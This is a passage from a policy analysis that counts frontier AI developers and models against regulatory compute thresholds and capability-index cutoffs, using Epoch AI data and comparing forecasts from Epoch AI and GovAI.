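| China | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 13 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |

The columns for 10^26 matter because California, New York and South Korea all use that threshold. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, followed by Grok 4 in July. Claude Opus 4 may also have passed it. Its estimate in the mid-2025 list is 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but the later data have no figure for it. Someone relying only on public estimates would therefore conclude that California's law certainly applies to xAI and perhaps to Anthropic.

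That count is very probably too low. Epoch's data contain no compute estimates for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which all came out in late 2025, or for most other recent closed models. Some of these models may be above 10^26. By the reasoning that put o3 on the list, the three named models are probably all above 10^25. Including them would raise the number of models above 10^25 but not the number of developers, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are already on the list. The totals in the table are therefore minimums, and they are a year old. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

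Epoch AI's research summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, even though the summary links to polling from July 2026. This is surprising because the same summary says that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

One explanation is that developers slowed the growth of their largest training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods, and that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. On the estimates above, Grok 4 took about seven and a half times as much compute as GPT-5. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who describes the experiments as preparation for a large run, so a slowdown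 might not last. The other explanation is that the runs kept growing but developers didn't disclose them. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, and both could be true.

A rule with a higher compute threshold also covers a more American group of companies, at least according to public estimates. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* showed that the United States had just over half of the known models above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model, and China had a quarter. Above 10^25 FLOP, the shares were 78% and 14%. Above 10^26 FLOP, every known model was American.

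Adding up compute gives a different picture from counting models. Poleg, who charts Epoch's data up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China together have nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. But total compute is a poor guide to the number of developers, because one huge run can outweigh many smaller ones. Grok 3 alone used more than three times as much training compute as the seven non-American models on the mid-2025 list combined.

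### Which developers are still in the race

Thirteen is the number of developers that have *ever* passed 10^25 FLOP. Developers join this count and never leave it.

A developer stays in the count even after it stops competing at the frontier. Inflection, one of the thirteen, was among the first companies to reach the threshold, with Inflection-2 in November 2023, and it released Inflection-2.5 in March 2024. That same month, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. What remained of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses and hasn't competed at the frontier since.

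Z.ai's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, both from 2024, are on the list. Epoch estimates that Z.ai's later models GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Z.ai moved to smaller training runs, but the test results for GLM-5.2 suggest that it is still competing. A cumulative count would include Z.ai because of its old models, while a count of new models above the threshold would leave it out, even though it is more relevant to regulators now than it was in 2024.

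Entry has also slowed, judging by release dates. OpenAI, Inflection and Google passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023, eight more developers did so in 2024, and only Huawei and Alibaba did in 2025. Secrecy may explain part of the slowdown, since a new entrant that publishes nothing is hard to spot. Entry has also slowed partly because some of the strongest newer competitors have stayed below the threshold. Epoch puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 3.6 × 10^24.

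A simple way to count active developers is to include only those that announced a new model above the threshold within some recent period. For 2025 that leaves seven: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Huawei and Alibaba. Meta qualifies only through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch listed it. The six that drop out are Inflection, Z.ai, ByteDance, Nvidia, Mistral and Aramco. Some of these may have trained a large model whose compute outsiders couldn't measure. For example, Epoch has no compute figure for Mistral Medium 3, which came out in May 2025. Seven is still a better estimate than thirteen of how many developers were training at this scale in 2025.

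Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the computing capacity of five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five are also among the seven, but Epoch chose which developers to include, so its list doesn't show that there are only five.

Epoch has changed its definition of a "frontier model". In September 2025 it applied the label to models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. By the time its database had grown to 3,600 models, Epoch had narrowed this to the top five. Counts from before and after the change aren't comparable, so a reader who counts frontier models should check the date of the data.

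### What an outside count misses

The rules are premised on who *can* build a frontier model, but a list of models shows only who has built one and announced it. As of late 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Only Google and Meta are among the thirteen developers. Microsoft was one of the seven companies that Epoch searched exhaustively, and none of its models made the list. So at least three companies that weren't counted had, or could probably have assembled, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Such a run also takes skilled staff, but these companies could hire them, as Microsoft did from Inflection.

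The list can also miss models that developers train and keep for internal use. Llama 4 Behemoth is on the list before its release only because Meta had announced it. This gap particularly affects California's law, under which a training run above 10^26 FLOP counts even if the company never releases the model.

Epoch tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits. Its summary puts the largest known one, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a training run using the whole data centre would reach 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours and 10^26 in a little over four days. A satellite image can show that the building exists and roughly how much power it can use, but not what the chips were used for on particular days. Capacity estimates can therefore rule out a large run by a company without access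 to enough chips, but they can rule out almost no runs by the largest companies.

Other information is published late. Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI took figures for their research compute spending from their listing documents. By then, two years had passed since Z.ai's first model above the threshold. A private company may never publish such figures.

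Epoch also revises its compute estimates for older models. Between the mid-2025 list and the later data, it cut its figure for Grok 3 from 4.6 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.6 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither cut moved a model across a threshold, but a cut of the same size, about a quarter, would put all six borderline models below 10^25 FLOP.

The count will probably miss more models as 10^25 FLOP becomes cheaper. Epoch searches automatically for new models every week and says it usually adds major ones within two weeks. But it focuses on notable models, such as those that set a benchmark record or have many users, and it warns that models far behind the frontier are less likely to be notable or publicly documented. An older threshold, 10^23 FLOP, gives an idea of what to expect. Only two models exceeded it in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*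 (2024). By October 2024, 127 models were known to have exceeded it, and another 94 probably had, but Epoch couldn't confirm their compute.

### What the EU's notifications reveal

The Commission should be able to do much better than this, because providers know their own training compute and have to report it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, request access to a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

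The European Commission has so far published very little of what it knows. Its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, written shortly before those powers took effect, confirms that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has held technical talks with them about compliance. It adds that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the code of practice. The AI Office must therefore have some idea of how many there are, but the page gives no number or names. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires. Some websites refer to a first official list but cite no Commission document to support this.

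When the list appears, it may look quite different from Epoch's. It will cover only models on the EU market, so it will leave out any model sold only in China or Saudi Arabia. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, so a first edition could omit most of the 33. It could also include models that Epoch places below the threshold, since the Commission's counting rules include compute that outsiders often can't see. The list will also omit any model whose provider has persuaded the Commission that it poses no systemic risk.

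The two totals therefore won't be directly comparable, so comparing the developers' names would be more useful. If the Commission lists a developer with no model on Epoch's list, analysts will have their first direct evidence of what Epoch's search has missed.

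## Counting developers by what their models can do

A count of developers above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses any developer that trains a strong model with less compute. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a little over half the threshold, and gives it a score of 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and scores 126. The EU's presumption therefore covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable and took little more than a quarter of the compute.

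Training methods improved a lot in the three years between those two models, but models of the same age can differ almost as much. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 139.9. xAI's Grok 3, released a month later, took a hundred times as much compute and scores 139.2.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Counting developers by capability is hard because models of different ages have mostly been tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 would score near zero on many current benchmarks, and new models would score near 100% on those from 2023. Educational testing has a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, which comes from that field, addresses it by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

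In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

The formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 88% on benchmark X and model B scores 50%. B's ability equals X's difficulty, and A's ability is 2 higher than B's. On an easier benchmark Y, which A never took, B scores 88% and model C scores 50%, so B's ability is 2 higher than C's. A's ability is therefore 4 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that A would score 98% on Y.

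The ECI adds a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A steep slope means a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of pattern puzzles, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% as a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, it rises only from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near 145, but is of little use for models far above or below that level.

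### How the index is fitted, and what its intervals mean

The current index uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, the researchers rescale multiple-choice benchmarks so that random guessing scores zero, and they correct for known errors in benchmark answers. If a model can run at several levels of effort, they take its best score on each benchmark. To be included, a model needs at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low.

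A Bayesian procedure then estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once from benchmark scores alone, without information about compute, release date or developer. The raw numbers have no natural units, so Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. If that still holds, the 22 points between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 correspond to about a twentyfold difference in task length.

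Each score comes with a 90% credible interval. If the formula is right, there is a 90% chance that the model's capability, measured relative to the two anchor models, lies in that range. The counts below rely on tables from May and September 2026, whose intervals came from an older method, the bootstrap. The analysts redrew the benchmark results at random many times, allowing repeats, and refitted the index each time to see how much each score moved.

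Neither kind of interval accounts for developers tuning their models to do well on these benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their scores too high. Both kinds of interval also assume that one number can describe a model. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* disputes this because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, and it refits the data with four separate skills.

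Google DeepMind, one of the ranked companies, funded the paper behind the index's method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index itself is independent.

### Two counts

The table gives each developer's best score in the May and September data, and the release date of its first model to score 150 or above. A score of 150 was GPT-5's level, and the best in the world, in August 2025. The September data are the latest full set.

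| Developer | Best score, May | Best score, September | Reached 150, by May's scores | Reached 150, by September's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 156.18 | 162.48 | 5 Feb 2026 | 5 Feb 2026 |
| OpenAI | 159.35 | 161.71 | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | 151.60 | 157.33 | 20 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 |
| Google | 156.63 | 157.12 | 18 Nov 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 |
| Alibaba | 150.16 | 156.42 | 20 Apr 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
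| xAI | 154.28 | 156.15 | 17 Feb 2026 | 17 Feb 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 146.46 | 155.18 | no | 31 Jul 2026 |
| Meta | 155.11 | 155.16 | 8 Apr 2026 | 8 Apr 2026 |
| Z.ai | 149.94 | 152.02 | no | 7 Apr 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | no score | 150.17 | no | 15 Jul 2026 |
| MiniMax | 147.44 | 147.76 | no | no |

In May, four developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had a model within 5 points of the best one, and xAI missed that cutoff by 0.07 points. In September, only Anthropic and OpenAI were within 5 points, and Moonshot AI missed the cutoff by 0.15 points. Eight developers were within 10 points in each month.

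The number of developers at or past 150 rose from seven in May to ten in September. Only OpenAI had reached that level in August 2025.

Seven of these ten companies are also among the thirteen known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. The other three are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, an American start-up. DeepSeek came very close to 10^25, since Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Six of the thirteen are not among the ten. Nvidia and Mistral have scores of about 143, and Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco have no score in the September data. A missing score isn't evidence of a weak model, so the capability count can also miss capable developers.

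*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a top score of 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set that record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. A developer would now need 169 to be within 5 points of the top and 164 to be within 10. No model in the September data scores that high. The six other developers that were within 10 points in September would have had to gain 6.7 to 8.8 points since then to stay there. Some may have done so. Google has released Gemini 4, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a competing index, reported a further small gain from the Gemini 4 Neon version in November. Without a full table, we know only that at least two developers are within 5 points of the top and at least two are within 10. The number of developers past 150 is probably still ten or more, since a developer's top score rarely falls.

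### How much the counts depend on uncertain scores

Two developers miss a cutoff by less than 0.2 points, so the next table gives each count as a range. The low figure includes only developers with a model whose whole interval is above the cutoff. The high figure includes every developer with a model whose interval reaches it. Both figures treat the leader's score as fixed.

| Count | May | Range | September | Range |
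|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the best model | 4 | 2 to 8 | 2 | 2 to 7 |
| Within 10 points of the best model | 8 | 4 to 10 | 8 | 8 to 9 |
| At or past 150 | 7 | 4 to 10 | 10 | 9 to 11 |

The number within 5 points could be anything from a duopoly to a crowd. The other two September counts are much firmer.

The May ranges are probably too wide. In that table even GPT-5 has an interval, from 146 to 158, although its score is 150 by definition. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about the scale as a whole. This uncertainty moves many models up or down together and has less effect on the distances between them. A better method would be to redo the count in every bootstrap sample and report how often each total occurs. Epoch AI already compares open and closed models this way.

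Refitting can change a count even if nobody releases anything. Among the models that already had scores in May, GPT-5.5 Pro's score is 2.4 points higher in September, while the best models from Google, Meta and xAI score lower by about 2 points or more. Counting only these models, the number of developers within 5 points of the top drops from four to one, and the number within 10 drops from eight to five. So the fall from four developers to two between May and September mostly doesn't reflect anyone pulling ahead, and the four were probably never that close in May.

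In the same exercise, the count at 150 stays at seven, although Z.ai comes in and Alibaba drops out until its next model. This count compares every developer with GPT-5, whose score is fixed on the scale, rather than with the current top model. Individual dates are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the September data, and if it had scored 0.03 more, Anthropic's date would be 24 November 2025 instead of 5 February 2026.

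Comparing scores across older versions of the index is even worse. Kimi K2 scored 134.84 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 140.60 in the May 2026 table. Anyone tracking the number of developers over time should use one version of the data and count backwards through the release dates, rather than combine counts published at different times.

### Models built on someone else's weights

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and releases the result under its own name. Is that a new developer?

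The ECI data count an organization that builds on another developer's model as a developer. The May table credits Hermes 2 Theta to Nous Research and Arcee AI, and Tülu 3 70B to the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, though both models started from Meta's Llama 3 family. Neither model has an ECI score, so they don't affect the counts above. But a company that did the same with Kimi K2.5 would start at around 148 and might need only a couple of points to join the group past 150. Cursor, whose Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, has no score in either table.

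Which developers to count depends on the purpose of the count. A supervisor who wants to know how many companies could advance capability should count those that trained their own base model, because the others depend on another developer's next release. For assigning legal duties, the EU's one-third rule is a reasonable compromise. A count of who can use a dangerous capability should include every organisation that holds the weights, even those that never trained anything. It seems best to report developers with their own base models as the main figure and list the rest beside it. That figure still includes some borrowed capability, because a developer can train its own base model partly on the outputs of a stronger one.

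The tables also list some Gemini models under Google DeepMind and others under Google DeepMind and Google together, and they credit GLM-4.6 jointly to Z.ai and Tsinghua University. A program that counts distinct names in the developer column will therefore overcount developers.

### More Chinese companies near their national frontier

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It judged the model the most capable from any Chinese developer at the time, though still behind the leading American models. CAISI also reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier and at the global frontier for open-weight models.

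The ECI data are mostly consistent with this. By the September scores, two Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were within 5 points of the best Chinese model in early November 2024. A year later there were four, with Moonshot AI in the lead and Z.ai just inside the cutoff. Some of that growth may come from better coverage, since several Chinese models from 2024 have no score. By September 2026 the number had fallen to three because Z.ai had slipped to 5.3 points behind Moonshot AI.

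CAISI's results also show the risk of relying on one scale, because a developer can be in the group on general capability but well behind it on the skills that worry regulators most, such as hacking. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84% on GPQA's science questions, close to GPT-5's 87%, and beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. But on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%. The older Claude Opus 4 is 3 points below Kimi K2 Thinking on the ECI, yet it did better on both of CAISI's hacking benchmarks and on software engineering.

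### Whether a broad second tier refutes the premise

One company had a model at GPT-5's level in August 2025, and a year later ten did, including four Chinese developers and a start-up. Eight developers were then within 10 points of the leader. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 10 points is less than nine months of progress. These figures are the basis for the argument that a law written for a handful of firms in 2025 would be out of date before its first full year of enforcement.

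User votes show a similar pattern. On Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 rating points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Alibaba and DeepSeek were also in the top tier. By the standard rating formula, users would prefer Anthropic's best model to DeepSeek's only about 61% of the time. But this is weaker evidence of similar capability than it looks, because most users' questions, like those in a saturated benchmark, are too easy to separate two very good models.

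The opposing case is that matching last year's best model is a different achievement from building this year's, and only three companies appear to have done the second. In the September data, 13 models had raised the top score since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States.

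The real gap to the top may also be larger than the gap in scores. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that leading closed developers don't always release their best models. Both would make the followers look closer than they are. The jump to 174 in November widens the gap further, unless the others have made similar jumps that nobody has published.

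Both cases are sound, but they concern different rules. If a rule is meant to show officials new capabilities as soon as any developer reaches them, two or three companies matter most, and the premise that there are few developers still holds. That premise fails if a rule is meant to limit a fixed level of capability to a few developers and that level is near GPT-5's. The count of ten developers is reliable enough to support that conclusion, and it understates how many people have access to this level of capability. Kimi K2.6 scored above 150 in both tables, and Moonshot AI published its weights on 20 April 2026, so anyone with enough hardware has been able to run a model of that level since then.

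## Forecasting how many models will cross the thresholds

A compute threshold written into law stays in force for years, so lawmakers need to know roughly how many models will exceed it later, as well as how many do now. Two research groups published forecasts in spring 2025, and both expected the number of models above a fixed threshold to rise steeply. Enough time has passed to check the first part of each forecast.

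### How Epoch AI's forecast works

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is the more detailed of the two. It projects the largest training run of each year, estimates how much smaller the other training runs will be, and counts the models above the threshold.

The compute of the largest run is the product of three numbers:

largest run = cost of the chip cluster × FLOP per second per dollar × running time

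At the start of 2025, a leading cluster cost about $3 billion. An H100 chip cost $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of servers and networking, and a large training run lasted about 100 days. If each chip cost $36,000 and achieved 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, the cluster had about 83,000 chips and the run used 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the estimates for Grok 3, the largest model at the time.

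From there, the median scenario has spending growing about threefold a year, performance per dollar 1.3-fold, and running time 13%. Allowing for rounding, this reproduces the historical trend, in which the largest run grew 4.6-fold a year. By 2030 the largest cluster costs $200 billion. (Tripling $3 billion every year would pass $200 billion during 2028, so average growth in the scenario must be slower than the stated trend.)

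The next step is to estimate the compute of every other model. Epoch AI took notable models from 2010 to 2024 and expressed each one's compute as a fraction of the largest run's compute. A few models came close to the largest, and many were far smaller. Epoch AI found no clear trend in this distribution over time, so it assumed that future models would follow it too, except that it adjusted the top so that a chosen number of models have more than 10% of the largest run's compute.

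The number of new notable models with a compute estimate has grown 18% a year since 2010. At that rate, there would be 162 in 2030.

Finally, the program draws that many models at random from the distribution, counts the ones above the threshold, and adds that year's count to the running total. For example, if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the largest run of the year is 10^28 FLOP, a model drawn at 2% of the largest run has 2 × 10^26 FLOP and counts, while one drawn at 0.5% has 5 × 10^25 FLOP and doesn't.

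### Three scenarios and what separates them

Epoch AI ran the model with three sets of assumptions. In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative one, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers get enough money to train models near the frontier.

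| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

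In the early years, the total above 10^26 depends mostly on how many models are near the largest run, because only those reach the threshold. By 2030, that number hardly matters because the largest runs are so far above 10^26 that an average notable model reaches it too. The total then depends more on how many notable models there are and how their compute is distributed. That distribution has varied from year to year, and using the pattern from 2010 instead of the one from 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

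Spending on the largest cluster ranges from $30 billion to $1 trillion, but it has a smaller effect than that range might suggest. Better chips and longer runs matter even less, since Epoch AI is less uncertain about them. But in a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that an end to that trend could slow growth after 2027 unless developers use more chips to compensate.

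Epoch AI also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, around half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have by then. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considered plausible but unlikely. These figures are lower than those in its first draft, which had larger clusters and implied more power than seemed reasonable.

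As a further test, the researchers fitted the model to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would exceed each of four thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when the researchers used data only up to 2019. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that the method works fairly well in the near term. But an error of five models is large when the true number is small, as it was above 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The researchers also extrapolated the trend in training compute directly, so the test provides little evidence about the spending assumptions.

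### The Centre for the Governance of AI's forecast

About a month before Epoch AI's forecast, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which covers the years to 2028. GovAI also built scenarios for how each year's models would be distributed over training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. Its main data came from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so the two forecasts aren't independent. If the database is misleading about the past, both will be wrong in the same direction.

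GovAI forecast, with 90% intervals, that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. GovAI took the higher threshold from the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule since withdrawn, but California, New York and South Korea use the same threshold.

Epoch AI's median scenario has 80 models above 10^26 at the start of 2028 and 235 two years later. Steady percentage growth between those dates would give about 137 at the end of 2028, near the top of GovAI's range. Epoch AI therefore expected somewhat faster growth than GovAI, although its conservative scenario of 61 models by 2030 would fit at the low end of GovAI's range.

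Both groups forecast that each year will add more models above a fixed threshold than the year before. GovAI forecasts a much steadier number for a threshold that moves with the frontier. In its median forecast, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

### Why a fixed threshold catches more models each year

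Suppose developers release 20 models in every period. Four are trained with 10% to 100% of the largest run's compute, six with 1% to 10%, and ten with 0.1% to 1%. These counts stay the same from one period to the next, while the largest run's compute grows tenfold. At 4.6-fold a year, that takes about eighteen months.

| Largest run | New models above a fixed 10^25 FLOP | New models above a tenth of the largest run |
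|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 4 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10 | 4 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 20 | 4 |

In the first period, the fixed threshold is a tenth of the largest run, so both rules count the same four models. In the second, it is only a hundredth of the largest run, and the middle group exceeds it as well. By the third, every model exceeds it. The running total of models above the fixed threshold rises from 4 to 14 to 34, even though the number of releases per period stays the same and no new developer enters.

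After that, no more than 20 models per period can exceed the fixed threshold unless developers release more. Developers are releasing more, so the forecasts keep rising. Much of this has already happened with the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI counted over 40 models released in 2023 alone that exceeded it, when the largest models used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The number of models above the relative threshold stays at four because the example keeps four models near the top. If developers released 40 models in the same proportions, eight would exceed the threshold. GovAI's steady count of 14 to 16 models is therefore a forecast of how concentrated AI development will be. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models in this group, which shows how uncertain that concentration is. Epoch AI describes the historical trend for this number as weak.

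Applying a relative threshold also requires knowing how large the largest run is. A regulator that receives reports from every developer could work this out, but the public currently can't.

### The forecasts against the record

In Epoch AI's median scenario, 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. Public estimates for that date show two, both from xAI, or three if Claude Opus 4 is counted. In early 2024, Epoch AI had also calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if compute kept growing fourfold a year, but the first model known to have done so came out in February 2025.

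At least some of the shortfall is real. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 probably didn't exceed 10^26, although it had seemed certain to.

Anthropic has since provided better evidence. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a recent statement by the company that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers *most* of the Claude models released in 2026, so the biggest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. Even so, a leading developer released several strong models in a year and kept most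 of them at or below a level that the forecast expected dozens of models to pass. Secrecy can't explain that, because Anthropic disclosed it.

Developers don't seem to have been short of chips either. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Developers more likely used the chips for other things and relied on better training methods. Epoch AI leaves such improvements out of its model because it found little evidence about how they affect spending.

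Chip supply could still hold back the later years of the forecast. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, it outpaces total capacity, so it must use a growing share of the world's chips or run for longer. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in total capacity slows to that rate, the median scenario will be hard to sustain until 2030.

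Undisclosed training compute accounts for an unknown share of the gap. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the models in the data she charts have no compute estimate, and that these are mostly frontier models. Almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate. Models that OpenAI or Google trained in 2026 would therefore hardly show up in a public count of models above 10^26 FLOP.

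For this reason, nobody outside the companies and their regulators can properly test the forecast for the start of 2027. If the median of 30 is right, public estimates must be missing about 27 models above the threshold, each with its own training run. Given Anthropic's statement, that looks like too many. The conservative figure of 10 is a better guess, since it requires only seven or eight unseen models from all developers together. Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies could settle such questions right away because they already have the numbers.

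Limited disclosure makes it hard to judge GovAI's forecast for a relative threshold. GovAI expected 14 to 16 models in 2025 to have at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Seven models with public estimates did: GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth. At least eight more models from that year have no estimate, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. If all eight qualified, the total would be 15, which is within the forecast range.

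It is too early to judge GovAI's ranges for 2028. Public estimates show at least 36 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, or about 12 a year since GPT-4. Reaching the bottom of GovAI's range, 103 models, would take about 22 new models a year from then on, and reaching the top, 306, would take 90. The bottom seems well within reach, because such runs are becoming much cheaper and the public count misses many models. For 10^26 FLOP, reaching even the bottom of the range would take 14 new models a year, compared with two or three in 2025.

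### What the forecasts leave out

Both forecasts use data on notable models, which works well near the frontier but badly below it. When Epoch AI published its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI warned that two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true number could be four or more times its projection. In the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP would be about that far below the frontier by 2030, so a regulator using that threshold might face many more than 235 models.

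Epoch AI's projection also counts only new training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. It would therefore leave out a model such as Cursor's Composer 2.5, even if the EU's one-third rule made Cursor a provider.

Epoch AI did not forecast the number of developers, which it listed as a priority for future work. It also did not try to predict how regulation would affect the number of models above the thresholds. A developer whose planned training run is slightly above a threshold has a reason to make it smaller, especially now that better methods can make up for the lost compute.

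A forecast of the number of models is a poor guide to the number of developers, because the number of models per developer can change. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models from 12 developers, or 2.75 each. At that ratio, GovAI's forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 would imply 37 to 111 developers, far more than the handful of companies that the European Commission had in mind. If the thirteen developers already past 10^25 trained all the new models instead, they would average between 8 and 24 models each, and supervisors would have far more models to check from the same number of companies.

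## Measuring how far followers trail in general capability

How quickly more developers reach a fixed level of capability depends on how far followers trail the leaders. Estimates from spring 2026 of the lag for the best open-weight models range from about two months to ten. The analysts used different tests and different methods of converting scores into time.

### Time lag and capability gap

The time lag is how long a follower takes to reach a given level of capability after a leader has reached it. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on the same date.

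OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several benchmark thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to pass. The lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months. By then OpenAI had released the full version of o1, so R1 had caught up with an older model and could still have trailed the frontier at release.

An analyst can describe those 4.3 months from either end:

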